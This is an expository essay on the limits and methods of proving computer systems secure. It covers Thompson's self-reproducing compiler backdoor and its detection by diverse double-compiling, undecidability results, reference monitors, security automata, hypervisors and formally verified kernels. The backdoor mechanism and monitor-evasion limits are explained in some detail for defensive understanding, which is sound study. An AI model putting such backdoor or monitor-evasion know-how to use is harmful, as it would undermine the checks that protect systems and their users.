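Thompson began with a harmless example of a compiler that contains information missing from its source. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept \v as a name for the vertical tab, character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new version of the compiler gets it from the version that compiled it.

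The attack uses the same mechanism. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a second password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so Thompson added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new version. The second alteration works like a program that prints its own text. After compiling and installing the altered compiler once, an attacker can delete both alterations from the source. The installed compiler will still insert them into every new version it compiles from the clean source, and the login programs those versions compile will still accept the second password.

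According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim. The victim noticed nothing, even with a disassembler, which displays machine code in readable form, because the compiler had altered that tool too.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He added that an attacker could also target a processor's microcode, where a well-hidden change would be almost impossible to detect. Candle's proof partly addresses this, since it covers the machine code as well as the source. But HOL4, which checked that proof, also depends on a compiler, and a corrupted compiler could in principle have made it accept a false proof.

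However, a clean tool on another computer could find the code that Thompson's attack hides in the compiler's machine code, so the attack is not an impossibility result. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) separates the two kinds of problem in its list of nine challenges, placing "fundamental limits" among the difficulties of reasoning about a system and "infinite regress of trust" among the "sociotechnical" challenges.

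### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect a compiler like Thompson's. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second compiler for the same language, preferably from an unrelated supplier. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code will probably look different from the suspect's, but which should do the same job.
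2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Suppose the suspect compiler is clean, and its makers built it by compiling this source with an earlier copy of itself. It should then be identical to the result of the second step, because both times a compiler that does what the source specifies translated the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, the result of the second step lacks them, so the two will differ.

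A difference can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output. A match shows only that the suspect machine code corresponds to its source code. The source might still contain a backdoor, but people can now find it by reading the source.

The second compiler may have bugs or even its own backdoors, as long as they don't affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, or corrupt the computer that runs the test, to defeat it. Wheeler's dissertation defence slides include a formal proof of the method and demonstrations on a small C compiler, a Lisp compiler and the widely used GCC.

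In a mailing-list thread, Evron (2009) pointed out that the problem extends beyond compilers, along a chain of trust that ends only when people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that the test can cover other components if "compiler" is redefined to include them. Even then, the tester has to trust whatever makes the final comparison.

### What a second computer changes

Gödel's theorem, like undecidability, also applies to two computers that check each other. Suppose the first computer uses a formal system A and the second uses a system B, both strong enough for the theorem to apply, and that each system proves the other consistent. One can then argue inside A that if A were inconsistent, some finite proof would show it, and B could verify that proof and so prove that A is inconsistent. Since B also proves that A is consistent, B would be inconsistent, which contradicts A's proof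 that B is consistent. A therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that A is inconsistent. By the same argument, so is B.

Stronger axioms help, as they did for Harrison, but the first computer can check proofs that use them as well as a second computer can. The consistency of the stronger axioms is then also open to question. This is a minor worry for security, since nobody has found a contradiction in HOL or standard set theory, whereas intruders regularly exploit errors in code.

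A second computer can help guard against false reports by reading the first computer's memory or disk directly and comparing the contents with a known good copy, much as Wheeler's tester compares two compilers. This works only if the first computer's software can't interfere with the reading and an intruder who controls the first computer doesn't thereby gain control of the second. The disassembler in Thompson's experiment failed because the corrupted compiler could alter it.

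A successful comparison shows that the first computer holds the software its owner expects, but showing that the software is secure still requires analysis or proof. The second computer might also be corrupt, and so might a third used to check it. People can stop adding computers only when they have good reason to trust one without another computer's report, which is easier if that computer is simple enough to examine completely.

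## What the theorems do not rule out

No algorithm can judge the security of every system. It doesn't follow that no system can be proved secure, though some security researchers have drawn that conclusion.

### From "every system" to "any system"

In the Sandia National Laboratories report *Indirection and Computer Security*, Berg (2011) cited the finding by Engle and colleagues that no algorithm can confirm the security of every secure machine. Berg wrote that "systems can not be proven to be secure", and that the most anyone can say for a system is that it is not known to be insecure. Berg then said the security community should concentrate on systems that are "secure in practice", meaning that no adversary knows of a vulnerability they could exploit.

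The theorem is that every checker fails on some program. Berg's conclusion would require every proof to fail on every program, which simple examples refute. Turing's first machine prints 010101... forever, and reading its four rules is enough to prove that it never prints a 2. Such proofs are also possible for general-purpose computers. For example, a laptop with no network hardware will never send a secret key over a network, whatever programs its owner loads.

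Crispin Cowan, who worked on Linux security at Novell, made a similar argument in the 2006 conference talk *Turing Around the Security Problem*. According to its abstract, "reliably building secure software systems is actually provably impossible". But builders have an easier task than the checker in Turing's argument, which must handle any program, including one designed to defeat it. Builders choose what to write and can abandon a design that is too hard to prove secure.

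Harrison and colleagues, who proved the undecidability result for access rights, tried to prevent this misunderstanding in 1976. They wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". They said it meant only that verifiers had to consider restricted classes of systems or individual systems, which those verifiers had undoubtedly realised already.

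They compared the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same text. For example, if a grammar says only that an expression is either a number or two expressions joined by a minus sign, then 8 − 3 − 2 can mean 3 or 7. No algorithm can decide, for every grammar of the usual type, whether it is ambiguous. But a language designer can write a particular grammar and prove that it is unambiguous.

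Designers can also use the LR(k) test, which checks whether a grammar lets a program reading a text from left to right always work out its structure by looking no more than k symbols ahead. A grammar that passes is unambiguous, but failing doesn't prove that a grammar is ambiguous. Most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues wanted an equally useful test for access rights but expected it to be very difficult to find.

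### Proving one program

Even halting is provable for many programs. Suppose a program holds two whole numbers, x and y, and runs as long as both are positive. At each step, the user chooses whether it subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, or just subtracts 1 from y. Either way, 2x + y falls by 1. A whole number can't keep falling by 1 and stay positive, so the program halts whatever the user chooses. Turing proposed this method of proof in 1949, thirteen years after his undecidability result.

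Software can now search for such proofs. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Vardi, 2011) described a tool called Terminator that handled many real programs and found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. Its method may run forever on some programs, so it doesn't contradict Turing. Vardi thought it succeeded because most real programs halt for simple reasons, since programmers rarely think of deep ones. He urged computer scientists to give up their "unsolvability phobia".

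Vardi's explanation applies to programs whose authors want them to be understood. An attacker may deliberately write a program that is hard to analyse, so a computer that runs strangers' programs needs a way to reject such programs.

### Restricting programs, or rejecting some secure ones

A system can avoid these limits by accepting only programs from a class for which security is decidable, much as limiting each command to one operation makes safety decidable for access rights. The restriction has to suit the policy. For instance, even if a system accepts only programs that always halt, whether a program can leak a key is still undecidable.

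Some ordinary code is already simple enough for an algorithm to decide some of its properties. Jonathan Spring, in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, cites a study of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods, or functions, had at least one decidable property. Spring doubts this helps much while those methods exchange data freely with unrestricted code.

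People can also write in an unrestricted language and have their programs checked by a sound analysis, which never accepts an insecure program but may reject secure ones. An analysis that rejects every program is sound. An analysis is useful if it also accepts most of the secure programs that people want to run.

A sound analysis that always halts must reject infinitely many secure programs. If it rejected only a finite number, someone could add a list of those exceptions, and the analysis would then decide security for every program, which is impossible. But the theorems don't prove that people need any of the rejected programs, or that programmers can't rewrite them in a form the analysis accepts.

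Linux applies this approach to eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could compromise the whole machine, so a component called the verifier examines each program before it runs. Among other things, it checks that the program uses only permitted memory and finishes within a limited number of steps.

Suppose a program reads entry i of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 9. The value of i is always in that range, but the verifier can't prove this, so it rejects the program even though the program is safe. The programmer can then add a check that stops the program if i is out of range. The check never stops the program, but it lets the verifier prove that the read is safe.

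Such changes can be a burden. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes developers who have to learn how the verifier works internally and rewrite safe code just to satisfy it. The error message may not help them much, because it shows where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the information needed for the proof. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) presents a tool that locates the original problem. An AI model using the tool repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, compared with 22 without it.

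*BeePL* (2025) reports that the verifier has also accepted unsafe programs and that nobody has formally specified what it is supposed to guarantee. Even a sound analysis can have bugs in its implementation.

False alarms do more harm when an analysis only advises people than when it decides which programs can run. If the eBPF verifier wrongly rejects a program, someone has to rewrite it, but the kernel stays safe. Böhme points out that developers may overlook the real flaw when a bug-finding tool buries it among thousands of false warnings.

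### Real computers are finite

A common objection to all of these undecidability results is that a real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite-state machine. An algorithm with enough memory of its own could find every state that a particular laptop can reach, on any input, and compare each with the policy, so it is decidable whether that laptop is secure in this sense. The objection applies directly to Berg, who defined a computer as equivalent to a universal Turing machine with a bounded tape and then relied on a result that needs an unbounded one.

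The objection is correct for any fixed amount of memory, but people run the same program on machines of many sizes. The program Q from earlier simulates P and sends the key if P halts. If Q runs out of memory, it can stop without sending anything. Q is then secure on machines of every size if and only if P never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every P.

Even for a machine of fixed size, the algorithm may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues considered access-control systems whose commands can't create subjects or objects. In such a system with ten users, ninety files and four kinds of right, the matrix has 1,000 cells, because users count as objects too. Each cell can hold any combination of the four rights, so there are 2^4000 ways to fill the matrix, a number with 1,205 digits.

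They proved that deciding safety for such systems is complete for polynomial space. An algorithm can do it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and any other problem solvable within such a limit can be efficiently translated into a question about safety. As in their earlier proof, an access matrix simulates a Turing machine, but here the tape has a limited length. A fast general method for deciding safety would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

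The 1976 paper adds that the problem probably takes exponential time, but nobody has proved this. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3SAT, an NP-complete problem in logic, takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Aaronson reported in *Podcast about the Topic*. The new algorithm is still slow, because its running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which outgrows any polynomial by a wide margin.

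Exhaustive checking is impossible in practice even for a small memory. One kilobyte holds 8,192 bits and so has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

However, a proof can cover every state without checking them one by one. Suppose a program erases a password by writing zeros over a kilobyte of memory, one byte at a time. After i steps, the first i bytes are zero. This is true at the start, when i is 0, and each step keeps it true, so after 1,024 steps the whole kilobyte is zero. This argument covers all 2^8192 possible starting contents. A statement that stays true throughout a loop is called a loop invariant.

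Spring grants that loop invariants are powerful but argues that they don't make it feasible to verify a whole computer. If a program uses 3.5 gigabytes, and a single statement describes each kilobyte, there are still about 3.4 million statements. Each could be true or false, which gives about 10^1,028,912 combinations, but that number matters only if someone tries the combinations one by one. If a proof establishes each statement, the only combination left is the one in which they are all true. The hard part is finding millions of statements that are true, fit together and imply the policy.

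Spring also argues that a network connection gives a computer an effectively infinite tape, because the computer can send data out and read it back indefinitely. This is a good description of what the computer and the network can compute together. Security analysts, though, usually assume that an attacker on the network may send anything at any time. They then have to consider every possible message in every state of the computer, and the number of states is still finite. Similarly, the vestibule controller can receive button presses forever, but its table has only nine entries.

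### Whether undecidability explains everyday insecurity

Some researchers think undecidability also accounts for many of the flaws that attackers exploit. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* argues that every effort to implement some communication protocols securely fails because their designers unwittingly required programmers to solve an undecidable problem. A program that receives a message has to recognise whether the message is valid. If a format counts a file as valid only when some program inside it halts, for example, no receiver can recognise every invalid file. Spring, drawing on related work, lists PDF and HTML among the formats whose validity is undecidable.

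This explanation is plausible for particular formats, and it suggests designing simpler ones. Spring's broader version is less convincing. He argues that operating systems can't know in advance how much memory a program will need, so they trust programs to ask for it, and that this trust sometimes fails, as in the Heartbleed vulnerability of 2014. But Heartbleed came from a missing check in widely used encryption software. A request included a stated length for its contents, and the software sent back that many bytes without comparing the stated length with the real one, an easy check that no theorem rules out.

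Many other flaws are ordinary mistakes. According to Böhme, memory errors account for 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in practice, and some programming languages prevent large classes of them. Microsoft's browser security team found that turning off one feature that makes web pages run faster could block half of the attacks seen against Chrome. Böhme also gives economic reasons for insecurity. Vendors want to release products quickly, and buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Cowan likewise named social and economic factors alongside Turing's theorem.

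No tool can find every flaw in every program because the problem is undecidable, but that doesn't explain why companies ship software with flaws they know how to prevent.

### A proof covers a model, not the machine

Böhme gives a better argument than Berg's for doubting that anyone can prove a real system secure, and it doesn't depend on Gödel or Turing. Böhme argues that a proof is always about a model of a system, so attackers can break a security property of the running system even though the property still holds in the model.

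The argument applies even to the vestibule controller. Its table can be used to prove that the controller never enters a state with both doors open, but the proof assumes that the sensor works. If the outer door is stuck open and the sensor reports that it has closed, the controller will open the inner door on request.

An operating system has many more places where the model and the machine can differ. Böhme describes gaps between a specification and the program that implements it, between the program's source code and its machine code, and between the machine code and what the hardware does with it. For example, researchers had proved that the seL4 kernel protects confidential data, but the Spectre attack later got around the proof by inferring secrets from small timing differences. eBPF has a gap of the second type, because another component translates a program into machine code after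 the verifier approves it. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) warns that errors in this translation can make the program behave in ways the verifier never approved.

Explicitly stated assumptions can still be false. Böhme cites a study of two small security architectures with formal proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to attack the systems through each one.

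Böhme counts formally verified programs among the most secure ever written. He proposes to keep attacking a system even after proving it secure. Whenever an attack succeeds, the developers should correct the assumption or definition that let it through, fix the system, and prove it secure again.

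## What one computer can enforce by watching another

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a secret key. But a second computer that watches a program run only has to check whether the policy forbids the program's next step and, if so, stop the program before that step.

The program Q from earlier sends the key if and only if another program, P, halts. A monitor can keep the key secret without predicting whether P halts. It lets Q run and blocks the message that Q tries to send if P halts. If P runs forever, Q never tries to send the key, so there is nothing to block.

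### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from a machine and required every user to have clearance for everything on it. They offered little protection against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel the Air Force had asked to plan a solution.

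The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson gave three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the monitor can switch off the protection.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
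- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know that it works in every case.

Ordinary operating systems did not meet these requirements. Anderson's example was GCOS III, which ran on Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

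A reference monitor controls only what programs can reach. Anderson left identifying users, physically protecting the computer and securing communication lines to other measures, and assumed that the hardware works properly. Anderson also warned that someone might plant a "trap door" in the monitor while it was being built, and therefore recommended, twelve years before Thompson's lecture, that the monitor's builders either certify their compilers or check the compilers' output independently.

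### Virtual machines

Anderson described two places for such a monitor. One was at the centre of a new operating system that all users would share. The other was in a control program that gives each user a virtual machine, on which the user can run any operating system. We would now call that control program a hypervisor. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined it, under the name "virtual machine monitor", by three conditions:

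- **Equivalence:** programs behave as they would on the real machine, except for differences in timing and in the amount of memory and other resources available.
- **Efficiency:** the hardware executes harmless instructions directly, without the hypervisor's involvement.
- **Resource control:** programs cannot reach any memory or other resource that the hypervisor has not given them, and the hypervisor can take resources back.

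Popek and Goldberg considered processors with two modes. Every instruction works in supervisor mode, but some instructions trap in user mode, meaning that the processor passes control to a routine chosen in advance instead of executing them. An operating system normally runs in supervisor mode. Under a hypervisor, the guest operating system runs in user mode, and only the hypervisor runs in supervisor mode. If the guest tries to enlarge its area of memory, for example, the instruction traps. The hypervisor then determines how much memory to allow and imitates the instruction's effect.

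This method depends on trapping every sensitive instruction, meaning any instruction that reads or changes the state that the supervisor controls. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a post by a teacher of operating systems, summarises Popek and Goldberg's theorem that a processor can support a hypervisor if all its sensitive instructions are privileged, meaning that they trap in user mode.

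The PDP-10 computer did not meet this condition. Its instruction for returning to user mode, which an operating system would use when handing control to an ordinary program, did not trap. A guest operating system already runs in user mode, so the hypervisor would not detect the handover. It would continue to treat the ordinary program as the guest operating system and carry out privileged instructions for the program. The PDP-10 could still support a slower kind of hypervisor that interpreted the guest operating system's instructions in software instead of letting the hardware execute them.

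Popek and Goldberg's conditions cover much of Anderson's first two requirements but not the third. Resource control keeps guests out of the hypervisor's memory, and traps give the hypervisor control whenever a guest uses a sensitive instruction. But the conditions don't limit the hypervisor's size, so a hypervisor that meets them may be too large to qualify as a reference monitor. The theorem's model also leaves out input and output devices, which a proof about an actual hypervisor must include.

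### A monitor with two states

The rules a monitor enforces can be very simple. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider represented them as "security automata". Before each step of the program, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a rule for that step in its current state. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to the state the rule gives. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

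Schneider's first example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Here is the same policy for a single secret file:

| Current state | Program reads the secret file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet read | Already read | Not yet read | Not yet read |
| Already read | Already read | Terminate | Already read |

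The program may be able to compute anything a computer can, but the automaton has to track only one fact about it. Anyone can confirm from the six entries that the program never sends a message after reading the secret file.

This policy is stricter than "never send the secret", because it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. The looser policy would be much harder to enforce, because a program could encrypt or rearrange the secret before sending it, and the monitor would have to recognise it in every form.

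The table is useful only if the monitor correctly identifies which steps read data and which send messages. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the designers have to find them all.

A monitor can run several automata side by side, each enforcing its own policy, and terminate the program if any of them requires it. Designers can therefore divide a complicated policy into small tables. The monitor can skip steps that the policy allows and that leave the automaton's state unchanged. Memory-protection hardware can filter out these steps because it lets permitted accesses through and traps on the others.

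Schneider's automaton for access control has many more states, because its state includes an access matrix like the one that Harrison and colleagues studied, and users can grant rights over the files they control. A monitor can easily check each request against the current matrix, but Harrison and colleagues proved that, for access rules in general, it is undecidable whether a particular user will ever obtain a particular right. A monitor can therefore enforce a set of rules perfectly even though nobody can work out everything that the rules allow.

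### What a single run doesn't reveal

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a policy for which every violation happens at a definite moment in a run and cannot be repaired afterward. A monitor that can only terminate programs has to act at a definite moment, based on what the program has done so far. "Safety" has a different meaning in the access-matrix results, where it means that a right cannot leak.

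Suppose a provider must eventually deliver a service that a customer has paid for. The provider might still deliver no matter how long the customer has waited, so there is no definite moment when the violation happens. Terminating the provider's program would only make delivery impossible. Schneider's automaton for this case forbids the provider to do anything except deliver after the customer has paid, but the provider can comply by doing nothing.

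Adding a deadline turns the policy into a safety property, because a violation then happens when the deadline passes. But a monitor can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, since terminating the program doesn't stop the clock. If the deadline is a number of program steps, the monitor can prevent a violation by terminating the program before it reaches that number.

Monitors with more powers can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), considered monitors that can hold back a program's actions and carry them out later. Under one of their policies, a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the program performs the audit, then releases them together. If the program never performs the audit, it has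 no effect on the outside world, which the policy permits.

This method doesn't work for a policy that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but after the start, at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the program's actions until no files were open would never release them, even though the program obeys the policy.

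A monitor also can't hold back some actions. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it can't delay an email until it has seen what the program does with the reply, because there will be no reply until the email is sent.

The absence of hidden information flow is not a safety property either, because it depends on more than one run. Suppose two programs each read a secret bit and then print a word. The first always prints "yes". The second prints "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0, so it leaks the bit. But if the bit is 1, both programs read a 1 and print "yes", so a monitor that observes only these events can't tell them apart. The leak depends on what the second program would have printed if the bit had been 0. A monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, as the two-state automaton does when it blocks all messages.

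### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares Schneider's monitors, which neither analyse a program's text nor change it, with two methods applied before the program runs. Static checking analyses the program and accepts or rejects it, while rewriting changes it.

A static checker has to answer in finite time, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "The program halts within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, and the checker can run it for 100 steps on every possible input of that length.

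Monitors can enforce more policies than static checkers. For instance, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer uses to start up. A monitor can enforce a ban on such writes by blocking each attempt. A monitor can also enforce any policy that a static checker can, by running the same check when the program starts, as long as it has the same information about the program.

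Monitoring still isn't always the better choice. A static check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before the program runs. A monitor may stop a program partway through a task, and someone may then have to undo the completed part.

Monitors can enforce a policy only if violations are recognisable, meaning that some algorithm eventually identifies every program that can violate it. Hamlen and colleagues found two reasons why monitors can't enforce every such policy, contrary to what earlier researchers had thought.

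A monitor needs a way to intervene that doesn't itself violate the policy. If a monitor can only terminate programs, it can't enforce a policy that no program may terminate.

The other reason is that a monitor may recognise a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a device to one program at a time and has no way to take it back. A program returns the device by announcing that it has finished, and the policy forbids it to use the device afterwards. A monitor can detect the later use, but by then the service may have lent the device to another program. To block the false announcement, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the device again, which would solve the halting problem.

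A rewriter must always finish and produce a program that obeys the policy. If the original program already obeyed the policy, the new one must behave the same way. A rewriter can meet these conditions by inserting a monitor's checks into the program, but it can also enforce some policies that no monitor can.

Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. The policy requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not in its directory. A monitor might run two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and compare their behavior. But the copies could behave equivalently overall without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up with the other.

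A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and leaves its behavior unchanged if it would have ignored the file anyway. The rewriter therefore doesn't need to determine which the program would have done. A hypervisor can achieve much the same result without changing the program, by giving the guest a virtual disk that doesn't contain the file.

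| Policy | Static checking | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. To see why rewriting fails there, suppose some rewriter could enforce the policy. For any program M, one can write a program N that takes a number i and an input x. N runs M on x for i steps, halts if M halts within those steps, and otherwise runs forever.

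The rewritten version of N must halt on some input, and a search will eventually find one, a pair of a number j and an input y. The next step is to run M on y for j steps. If M halts within j steps, it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, the original N runs forever on the pair but the rewritten version halts, so the rewriter has changed N's behaviour. It may do that only if N violated the policy, which means that N never halts and therefore that M doesn't halt on any input. This procedure would decide whether M halts on at least one input, which no algorithm can do for every program.

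Whether rewriting can replace a separate monitor depends on whether the policy also applies to the monitor. Hamlen's lecture slides, *Enforceability Theory*, describe a policy that forbids a program from printing the secret stored at a certain address or reading that address. A program could still print the secret by guessing it, so the check has to compare the program's output with the secret. If a rewriter inserts this check into the program, the program violates the policy by reading the address. A separate monitor can read the address because it is not part of the program. The 2006 paper instead treats the monitor as part of the system that must obey the policy, and under that definition rewriters can enforce everything that monitors can.

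### The monitor is also a computer

The monitor is itself a computer, so it might seem to need its own monitor, and so on. Hamlen and colleagues write that a monitor with no more computing power than the programs it watches can't answer some questions about them.

However, a monitor can enforce a safety property without answering those questions, and its owners can trust it without answering them for every program. The monitor is a single program that its designers can keep small and unchanged. It receives information about what other programs do, but it doesn't have to run code that strangers supply. A person can check the six entries of the two-state automaton by reading them, without another computer, so the regress can end there.

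Reading the table doesn't establish that the whole monitor works. Schneider assumes that the monitor receives complete and correct information about the program's steps, that it can stop the program, and that the program can't alter the automaton's state or rules. These assumptions depend on the hardware and on the code that connects the automaton to the program. People have to be able to analyse this code too, and it may be much larger than the table.

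The reply therefore becomes weaker as the monitor grows or takes on more tasks. If administrators can load their own scripts into it, it is a general-purpose computer again, and checking the original code no longer shows what it will do. An AI system that supervises other programs is an extreme case, because nobody can tell what it will do by reading it, as they could with a table.

### The "perfect hypervisor"

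Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, proved that a perfect hypervisor can't exist on a computer with finite resources, which might seem to rule out secure hypervisors. Guri calls a hypervisor perfect if every program behaves under it exactly as it would on the bare hardware and takes exactly the same time, so that no program could detect it.

The proof supposes that a guest runs a second copy of the hypervisor, which runs a third, and so on. A perfect hypervisor would have to allow this, since it must behave like real hardware. But each copy uses some memory, so memory eventually runs out. The hypervisor must then either refuse to start the next copy or make room for it, for example by compressing data, which takes time. Guri argues that a program could detect either the refusal or the delay.

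A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If the hypervisor uses any memory, a guest that tries to fill all the real machine's memory will either find some missing or have to wait while the hypervisor makes room.

Popek and Goldberg's definition allows differences in timing and available resources, so Guri's theorem doesn't contradict theirs. Guri extends the result to containers, sandboxes and other "isolation layers", but only if they are supposed to imitate the bare machine exactly, with no overhead. The result doesn't settle whether one guest can read another's memory. A hypervisor that takes up a gigabyte and slows its guests by 5% is not perfect in Guri's sense, but it might still isolate them completely.

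The theorem matters more when a monitor has to stay hidden, for example when researchers study a virus that does nothing if it detects a hypervisor. The two-state automaton works even if a program detects it, because the program still can't send a message after reading the secret file.

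## Hypervisors with proofs, and the failures of those without

A hypervisor can serve as a reference monitor only if people can analyse all of it, and most hypervisors are much too large for that. They create and schedule virtual machines, operate network cards and disks, and include features that only some customers use. Much of this code runs with full privileges, so an error almost anywhere in it may let one guest read another's memory.

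In 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed enforcing isolation with a small, dedicated component, which he called a separation kernel. It should make the partitions of a single computer as independent as programs on separate computers, which can affect one another only through the cables between them. Each partition should appear to have a machine to itself, and data should pass between partitions only along permitted channels.

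The kernel stays small because it enforces decisions that other software makes, such as how much memory each partition gets and which one runs next. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, this makes separation kernels much simpler to implement than full operating-system kernels. The partitions can still run any program, but the kernel is one fixed program, which its designers can write with a proof in mind.

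### How a refinement proof works

A proof that a kernel isolates its guests usually has two parts. The first shows that a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel should do, guarantees that isolation. The second, called a refinement proof, shows that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

Suppose a specification records the owner of each page, or fixed-size block, of memory. Its only operation gives a page to a guest if the page has no owner and otherwise rejects the request. No sequence of these operations can give the same page to two guests.

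The code stores one number for each page, either 0 for "free" or the number of the guest that owns it. It also keeps a list of free pages so that it can find one quickly. The specification has no such list, so the proof must first say how the two descriptions correspond. Here, the stored numbers must match the owners in the specification, and the list must contain exactly the pages marked 0, once each. The proof then has two steps:

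1. The correspondence holds when the computer starts.
2. If the correspondence holds before the code carries out an operation, the specification allows an operation with the same result, and the correspondence still holds afterwards.

By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows, so the code never gives one page to two guests. If the programmer had forgotten to take a page off the list after giving it away, the second step would fail, because the list would contain a page whose number isn't 0.

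This method works for any property that depends on one run at a time. Confidentiality needs more care because it depends on comparing runs. If a specification allows a program to print either 0 or 1 in any circumstances, a program that prints a secret bit satisfies it but leaks the secret. One remedy is to write a specification that determines everything an observer can see.

### seL4 and SeKVM

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a refinement proof for seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Microkernels leave most of an operating system's work, including file storage and device drivers, to programs that run outside the kernel with fewer privileges.

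The team used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to show that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel. According to Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL*, the proof had about 250,000 lines when the team announced it, or nearly 30 for each line of C. The team estimated the total effort at about 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on the proof of seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years.

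Amazon reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code since then. They still test the unverified parts and some assumptions that nobody can state formally. In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware.

Verification took so much work that nobody was likely to verify a full commercial hypervisor. KVM, for example, is part of the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code. In 2021 researchers at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a version of KVM in which a small core controls the memory each guest can reach. Linux and the rest of KVM run outside the core with fewer privileges.

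The researchers proved that the core protects the guests' data even if an attacker controls Linux. Linux still handles disks and networks, so guests have to encrypt any secrets they send through it. In return, SeKVM keeps most of KVM's features, and the proof has to cover only a few thousand lines of code.

### What Amazon split off from its hypervisor

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine brings this design to a commercial cloud. EC2, the company's service for renting virtual machines, has used the Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. This hypervisor isolated customers from one another but also contained business logic and device drivers, and Amazon's engineers had not designed it for verification. *Nitro Enclaves*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as based on core KVM technology, so Amazon and the SeKVM researchers started with similar hypervisors.

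The engineers put the isolation logic into a new, smaller component and took away the larger hypervisor's direct access to guests.

| Task | Component responsible |
|---|---|
| Creating, scheduling and migrating virtual machines | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Choosing which resources each virtual machine gets | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Controlling access to guests' memory and processor registers | Nitro Isolation Engine |
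| Controlling access to input and output devices | Nitro Isolation Engine |

The Nitro Hypervisor must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a guest's state, and the engine checks each request before carrying it out. For example, the hypervisor can reuse memory that belonged to an earlier guest, but the engine always erases it first.

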